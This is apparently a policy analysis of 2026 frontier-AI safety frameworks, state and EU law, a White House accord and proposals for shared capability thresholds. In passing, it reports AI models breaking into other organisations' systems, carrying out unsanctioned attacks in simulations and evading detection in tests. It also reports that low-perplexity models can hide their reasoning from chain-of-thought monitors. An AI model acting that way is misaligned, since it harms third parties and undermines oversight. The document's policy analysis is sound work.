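Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change and still have reservations. They worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing its most capable models.

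The case for these rules is strongest for safeguards that are very expensive and achieve little unless others adopt them too, such as a long pause. It is much weaker for a filter that a company already runs at a reasonable cost. Anthropic's policy roughly follows this distinction, since its existing biological protections don't depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause doesn't follow it, because the clause could apply to any safeguard in an area where a competitor has been careless, including cheap ones that OpenAI could easily keep.

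### Marginal and absolute risk

These clauses reflect a disagreement about whether marginal or absolute risk should count. A model's marginal risk can be close to zero even when its absolute risk, the danger that remains once its safeguards are in place, is high.

Suppose Alder and Birch both release models without safeguards, and criminals use them for 100 attacks a year. If Alder withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to Birch's, and there would still be 100 attacks. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, but if both withdrew their models, all 100 attacks would stop. Marginal risk measures what one company would achieve by holding back, not whether the industry as a whole is acceptably safe. Mowshowitz makes a related point in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he objects to excusing OpenAI for practices that other developers share.

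The marginal argument makes sense for misuse, because a criminal can choose between similar models, but it makes little sense for a model that escapes its developer's control. If Alder and Birch each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Alder adds 4.75 percentage points to that chance, almost as much as the 5 it would add if Birch didn't exist.

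For dangers of this kind, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This assumes the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading companies. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that, because the chance of catastrophe in the model is 53% with two companies racing and 75% with three. But every company in the model is equally careful, so it leaves out the advantage Anthropic claims to bring.

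There is some evidence that Anthropic influences the industry. Other developers introduced frameworks after Anthropic did, and Williams and Freund point out that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. However, Anthropic gained this influence with a stricter policy than it has now, and other developers could copy the weaker version just as readily.

Developers can consider marginal risk without hiding the absolute risk. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must announce that it has, but the clause doesn't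 specifically require it to publish an estimate of the remaining absolute risk.

Meta's revised thresholds also move towards absolute risk. The earlier thresholds required a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a second model with the same dangerous ability might never have met them.

### Companies that delayed anyway

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays that their competitor clauses did not require. OpenAI paused some training in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. That month it also paused training of its most advanced models, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, InfoCom reports.

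This counts against the simplest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which every company cuts safeguards whenever competitors might. But OpenAI's own models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, and another such incident could have been very expensive. OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons to stop, much as Alder stays strict when relaxing would gain it too little.

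Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model from November until at least January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work hadn't progressed enough. He called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

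It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that outsiders can't check when Anthropic had originally planned to start, and that its products kept coming out on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. The rise doesn't prove that they welcomed it, though, because index funds were also buying the stock that day.

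Anthropic may also have expected others to show restraint. In September, the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None could be sure the others would follow through, but the endorsements made it less likely that a company that slowed down would be alone.

These delays lasted weeks or months, but making the most advanced AI safe may take far longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks even a slowdown by every American company would probably have to be part of an international agreement.

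## What laws and the White House accord require

A law also binds a company's competitors, so it could remove much of the pressure to weaken safeguards. Whether it makes protection more equal depends on what it specifies. Lawmakers could set the capability threshold, the safeguards, or what has to happen once a model crosses the threshold. California and New York have set none of these and instead require developers to write and follow their own rules. The European Union does much the same but adds conditions on the rules' content. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 doesn't mention thresholds.

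### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

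The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include how the developer defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company could set its threshold for cyberattacks very high and still satisfy this requirement.

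SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

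The last condition leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power company, the attack could cause billions of dollars in damage without meeting the legal definition. The companies' own rules go further than the law here, because OpenAI's High threshold and Google's critical level for cyberattacks can both cover help for human attackers.

The law is stricter about information that is already available. It excludes such information only if people can find it in a similar form from a source other than another AI model. A developer can't use this exclusion for its model's advice on weapons on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same advice. This rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument, although the developer can still consider competitors when it chooses its safeguards.

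A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Previously, a company that did this risked little beyond its reputation. Companies can still change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material.

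The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Officials do receive some information directly. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the summaries cover only what the company has assessed.

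Developers below the revenue limit don't need a framework, however capable their models are. They must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of a large developer, and it requires the framework to cover the same subjects as California's law does.

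New York's wording differs slightly from California's. The text published by the New York State Senate requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A developer that writes in its framework only that it weighs a range of evidence might satisfy California's requirement but not New York's.

New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the earlier version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

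A new office in the Department of Financial Services will carry out the Act. The office can write rules to implement it, including additional reporting requirements, but the Act doesn't expressly let the office set thresholds or choose safeguards. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, so this requirement isn't a safety licence.

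Neither state requires an independent audit of a developer's safeguards. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties. Its report on each new model must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

Other states are following a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists an Illinois measure, S.B. 315, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

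### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific than either state's law about what a framework must contain.

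Under the Code, a developer sets risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. It must explain why it chose them and describe, at a high level, which safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The European AI Office, which oversees these developers, gets an unredacted copy of the framework. The Code requires "adequate" security but does not impose one of the RAND levels. Each developer sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outside attackers.

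The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but CSET says they have to decide in advance, so they can't simply raise their tolerance when a valuable product is ready to launch. They can revise the framework, but must explain what changed and why in a changelog.

The Code also requires the developer to determine before release whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risks, and it's supposed to release the model only once they are acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has accepted a more general condition on European releases than the two narrow commitments to delay in its own policy. It would still judge for itself whether the condition was met.

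The requirement that frameworks be "state of the art" has the most potential to reduce differences between developers. If most companies filter dangerous biology questions and one doesn't, regulators can ask why that company's framework falls behind. The Code allows alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety, so in principle it aims for similar protection rather than similar wording. However, regulators still lack a reliable way to measure the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

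*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It reports that Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta didn't sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show in another way that it does. Mistral was missing from Zhu's list of published frameworks, but by signing it committed to having one for any model that poses systemic risk.

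The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than either state could demand for a single violation.

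On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials an equivalent power.

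### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which signed for xAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and is meant to stop models from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.

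None of this sets the level of danger at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intends its filter to block only half of all dangerous requests, and it blocks half, the filter passes. An auditor might object that half isn't enough, but the accord provides no standard to support that objection.

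On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

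The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so one company might hire hackers to attack its systems while another hires accountants to review its paperwork. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually produce a shared minimum. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, aren't among the six signatories.

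The accord goes beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act by promising independent assessments. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until they are codified, a company that misses a deadline will face criticism but no penalty under the accord.

### A strict developer and a lax one

Suppose the hypothetical companies Alder and Birch are both large enough for SB 53 to apply. They have the same model, which breaks into a well-defended network in a third of attempts. Alder's framework requires vetted access once a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, while Birch's requires it at 60%. Both companies follow their own frameworks when Alder limits access and Birch releases the model to everyone with no safeguards against cyberattacks.

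California would probably treat both companies as compliant. Its Attorney General could act against Birch for misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith would be a defence. If Alder carelessly let unvetted customers use the model, it could owe up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, while Birch would owe nothing for letting everyone use its model. Alder could avoid this penalty by raising its threshold to 60% and publishing a justification. The penalty is too small to determine where a large company sets its threshold, but it creates a slight incentive to make weaker commitments.

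The result would be much the same in New York. Birch might have to explain in more detail how it arrived at 60%, but that explanation would help critics more than it would help the state change the figure.

Birch would have more trouble in Europe. It would have to justify its tier to the AI Office and explain why a model that succeeds a third of the time poses an acceptable risk. Officials could point to Alder's rule as evidence of the state of the art, evaluate Birch's model themselves and restrict its sale. Birch could reply that other measures, such as quickly banning suspicious accounts, protected equally well. The outcome would depend on the evidence and on the Commission's willingness to confront a large company. That willingness is hard to judge after a few months of enforcement.

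Under the White House accord, auditors would check Alder's vetting and whatever controls Birch had chosen to have. Both companies could pass.

| | Who sets the threshold | Who chooses the safeguards | What must happen after a crossing | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The developer | The developer | Whatever its framework says | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, from 2027** | The developer | The developer | Whatever its framework says | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
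| **EU Code** | The developer, in advance and with reasons | The developer, guided by the state of the art | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| **White House accord** | Nobody | The developer | Nothing specified | None |

### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI has separate documents for legal compliance and its own safety policy, and they define serious harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework, written for legal compliance, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, as in California's statute. The Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count under the first definition but not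 the second.

OpenAI says in the legal document that its framework may define catastrophic risk differently, partly because the framework is meant to cover practices beyond what the law requires. But the law is stricter than OpenAI's framework about the size of the harm.

The lower legal figure hasn't led to lower capability thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the second and third tiers in the legal document closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may think these thresholds also cover the smaller disasters. That's plausible for biological weapons, since a model that helps novices make a known pathogen could contribute to an outbreak of almost any size. It's less obvious for cyberattacks, where a billion dollars of damage might not require an especially capable model.

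The law has widened the list of dangers that OpenAI addresses. The legal document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which has its own thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and it sets none for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better.

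OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, which affects what the state can enforce. That document rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. It implies that further development also depends on acceptable risk, but it doesn't repeat the Preparedness Framework's explicit rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. If OpenAI had ignored that rule with Astra in August 2026, the Attorney General might have had a weaker case than if the company had released the model without safeguards. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so the law may not cover every promise either company has made.

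### How much to leave to developers

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 specifies little about how detailed a framework must be. The choice is harder because a company can be fined for breaking its framework, which makes precise promises risky. A developer that promises to block 95% of dangerous requests can fall measurably short, so it is much safer in court if it promises only "appropriate" filtering. More detail would let outsiders compare companies, but developers have little reason to provide it unless the state requires it.

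The study makes a good case for not fixing everything in law yet. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own protections, because they have much of the expertise, and on public bodies to check what they say. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". (Some of the study's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that will receive companies' reports.)

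Events in 2026 support the argument for flexibility. If a legislature had written AISI's test network, The Last Ones, into law in April, the test would have been badly out of date by December. Anthropic could drop its fixed lists of controls much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

But "trust but verify" requires the ability to verify, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. ARI goes further, arguing that developers shouldn't set safety standards alone because they may benefit from weak oversight and have backslid on safety over the past year.

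The immaturity of the science justifies letting developers choose tests and safeguards more than it justifies letting them decide how much danger the public should accept. Engineers know more than legislators about whether a filter works, but that gives them no special authority to decide whether a 1% chance of 50 deaths is tolerable. California and New York define how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but not how likely one must be before a developer has to act. The EU's Code also leaves that judgement to the company.

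## Proposals for a common minimum threshold

No law or accord yet sets a level of danger at which every developer must act. In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues try to work out what that level could be. They want a common minimum threshold, with one trigger point for all developers and one way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any developer could still act earlier. They propose one trigger for cyberattacks and another for automated AI research, but give no number for biological weapons.

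### The cost of releasing a model

For cyberattacks, the researchers start from their formula for expected harm: attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. They subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI, add up the results for every kind of attack, and multiply the total by the exposure factor for the form of release:

added harm = s × Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

Here 1 stands for the world with the model, 0 for the world without it, and s for the exposure factor.

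The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and they divide this sum among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. They expect 60% of the extra attempts to succeed, because the model completed AISI's test network, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. The added harm is

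5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The existing attacks cancel out because the researchers assume they continue as before. If the model also raised the success rate of those attacks from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

Public access to the model would add about $67.9 billion a year across all ten kinds of attack. The table shows how the estimate changes with the form of release.

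| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| **Public access** | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| **Public access with safety filters** | About 58% | $39.3 billion |
| **Vetted users** | About 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| **Internal only** | Close to 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these figures with the $1 billion property-damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of public access. A filter that stopped nine in ten attacks would still leave $6.8 billion in damage.

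Vetted access meets the target because the researchers assume it keeps out nearly all petty criminals. They expect it to work less well against state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers, and they put the exposure to this group at 9%. To check whether a real programme gets below 1.5%, auditors would need to know how often its identity checks accept the wrong people, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often criminals take over approved accounts.

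The comparison with California's law is loose because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes.

### A trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figure

The proposed trigger is much simpler than the harm estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed The Last Ones from start to finish, using at most 100 million tokens and the same software setup as every other model. The researchers also sketch higher levels for models that find flaws in real software on their own and for models that break into hardened targets.

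They chose "any completion" rather than a success rate such as 5% because no model released before 2026 had managed even one. The first completion therefore marks a clear change in ability, whereas setting the line at 5% rather than 4% would be hard to justify. This argument doesn't depend on the harm estimate, so the trigger would stay the same if cybercrime turned out to cost half as much.

The harm estimate does not match the trigger well. By the same calculation, public access to a model that never completed the network would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Applying the $1 billion limit would therefore require restricting models well below the trigger.

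The researchers want to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with their statistical method, Clopper–Pearson, one success always puts the lower end above zero, so a single lucky run can still decide the result. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. The researchers do say that testers should fix the number of attempts in advance.

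Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this trigger in April 2026. Both companies were already taking precautions, so the public might not have noticed a difference. But Anthropic would have been required to do something that its own policy left optional.

The two companies could also have kept their different safeguards, since the trigger doesn't determine how a developer may release a model. The researchers estimate that public access with filters leaves more than 100 times as much harm as vetted access. A common threshold would make developers act at the same point, but it could still leave the public much better protected from one company's model than from another's.

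Outsiders can already run tests like this one, but nobody can enforce the result. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, but not for failing to meet a shared minimum. The researchers suggest that the EU's Code of Practice, or a successor to California's law, could eventually provide that enforcement.

### How reliable the estimate is

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their figures. The $500 billion baseline has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because every other figure scales with it, the exposure needed to stay below $1 billion could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7.4% of public access. The researchers also chose the exposure factors themselves and adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to the baseline.

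The 60% success rate is questionable too, since The Last Ones has no defenders. Another estimate in the paper, for the same kind of attack, multiplies the chances of getting through each phase and comes to 8.4%. The researchers acknowledge this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

They also don't count the benefits of defensive uses of AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from common, low-skill crimes, against which they think defenders already use AI most effectively. Even if defensive AI prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion a year would remain, so they conclude that the harm from public access would still exceed $1 billion.

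This conclusion holds if any one of these assumptions changes, but not if all of them do. With the 8.4% success rate, the remaining $18 billion falls to about $2.8 billion, and with the lowest baseline as well, to about $0.55 billion. It's unlikely that all three assumptions are wrong in the same direction by this much. The estimate could also be far too low, because AI systems that attack on their own could make many more attempts than human criminals do.

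The estimate is most useful for comparing forms of release and for showing what auditors should measure, but it isn't accurate enough for deciding whether a company may release a particular model.

### Why there is no number for biology

Cybercrime leaves records that researchers can use to correct their estimates. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do.

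Tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because they cover the later stages of an attack poorly. The researchers found no biological equivalent of The Last Ones, a test from an independent body that covers a whole attack and was still hard enough to distinguish between models. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest, but other companies can't repeat them.

Multiplying the chances for each stage can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage and needs only one. If three independent routes each had a 2% chance of working, the chance of completing the stage would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. A calculation that included only one route would give 2%, about a third of that.

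The researchers therefore describe what a threshold could look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, with a range for their uncertainty, and many simulations would combine these estimates. A model might cross the threshold if at least a tenth of the simulations showed it doubling an attacker's chance of success. The help would have to come at the practical stages that stop most attackers today, since help with planning alone would change little.

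This rule would be cautious, because a one-in-ten chance of a large effect would trigger it. It resembles the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025. But nobody has yet collected the expert estimates the rule requires. The researchers also consider the companies' similar wording a weak basis for a common rule unless there is a common measurement.

### A speed limit for automated research

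For automated AI research, the researchers measure how fast a company's models are improving instead of estimating harm. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a company's best model scored C₁ at time t₁ and a later one scores C₂ at time t₂, the rate of progress is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The threshold compares r, a company's rate of progress, with r₀, its rate during a fixed period in the past. The baseline has to stay fixed because a moving one would rise as progress accelerated, and the company might never appear to break the trend. A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ over at least three months.

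For example, Anthropic's score rose 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later rose 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The second rate was about 2.7 times the first. Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the threshold, which would have required a gain of about 30 points in those 134 days.

The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's threshold. The researchers argue that this threshold is comparable to Anthropic's, which requires the pace of AI progress to double. Twice the normal speed for a year gives two years of progress, and five times the normal speed for three months gives 15 months. In both cases the company ends up one year ahead of the old trend. Google's phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either threshold.

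The two rules still differ greatly. A company that improved its models at four times the old rate for a year would be three years ahead of the trend without ever crossing the common threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the old rate, is far below the proposed minimum. The researchers chose the least demanding of the existing rules because every company had implicitly accepted it. This makes agreement easier, but the minimum would therefore add little to what Anthropic already promises.

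The measure also lags, because it reflects progress made before the newest model could help with research. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower. The measure doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, although the researchers think faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever the cause.

### A standards body to run the tests

A common threshold needs someone to run the tests and keep them up to date. On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body for this purpose. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. He hoped it would be operating by the end of the year.

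Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has called for an AI standards body. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would create benchmarks for dangers such as cyberattacks, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

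A 30-day review before GPT-6 Astra's launch might have revealed the unsanctioned attacks in simulations that AISI reported weeks after the launch. But a review that begins shortly before release wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

### OpenAI's thresholds and the problem with perplexity

OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. It wants limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before making its models more capable. OpenAI thinks safeguards at the first threshold should be judged mainly by whether developers can still monitor their models.

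The rule resembles OpenAI's own requirement for Critical models, except that it would apply to everyone. OpenAI doesn't give a number for any threshold, and it acknowledges that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". InfoCom points out that OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI does want some binding rules, since Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had called in September for mandatory national requirements based on a model's capabilities.

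OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

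OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities, even ones that nobody has thought to test for. A shared limit could therefore apply before anyone knew exactly what a new model could do. He also published OpenAI's own results, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the average loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently at a loss of about 0.76.

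Perplexity has serious limits as a common measure. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and the score doesn't correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, small improvements in the score could represent large leaps in ability.

The biggest problem is that perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains from reasoning step by step before it answers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's results show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models almost alike.

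Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits each word into two tokens and has an average loss of 0.5 per token, while another uses one token per word and has an average loss of 0.8. The first has the lower loss per token, but its loss per word is 1.0, so the second predicts the text better. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but outsiders still couldn't check OpenAI's results, because it measured its models on its own internal code.

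The case for perplexity is stronger as a warning that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning would reveal less of what they were doing. If the pattern holds, it makes sense for OpenAI to combine perplexity with proof of monitoring at the first threshold. Other tests would still have to show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon.

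### Amodei's proposals for a law

A few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an "early outline" with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety.

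Developers would have to assess the risks of training models, using them internally and releasing them. Government agencies or licensed testers would run mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If a model crossed certain capability thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

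The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. At Anthropic's recent pace of roughly one new model every five or six weeks, a company might finish one or two more models before the first was allowed to help with research.

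Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. It is also using the delay to its next model to improve alignment and weight security, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work. These steps give Amodei's proposals some credibility. They also show why he wants a law, since even Anthropic isn't voluntarily adopting the full wait he recommends for everyone.

| | What triggers action | Who checks | What follows |
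|---|---|---|---|
| **Anterola and colleagues** | A complete attack on the test network; progress at five times the old rate | Auditors, with enforcement once an oversight body exists | Stronger safeguards, which the developer chooses |
| **Hassabis** | Major risks that testers find before release | A US-led standards body | Possibly a coordinated slowdown |
| **OpenAI** | Thresholds in perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards before going further |
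| **Amodei** | Capability thresholds, and any more capable new model | Government agencies or licensed testers | A possible block on training or deployment; a wait before use in research |

Of the four, Amodei's proposal would do the most to make protection more equal, because someone outside the company could judge both the model and its safeguards. Some critics think it is still too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

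### Objections to a common minimum

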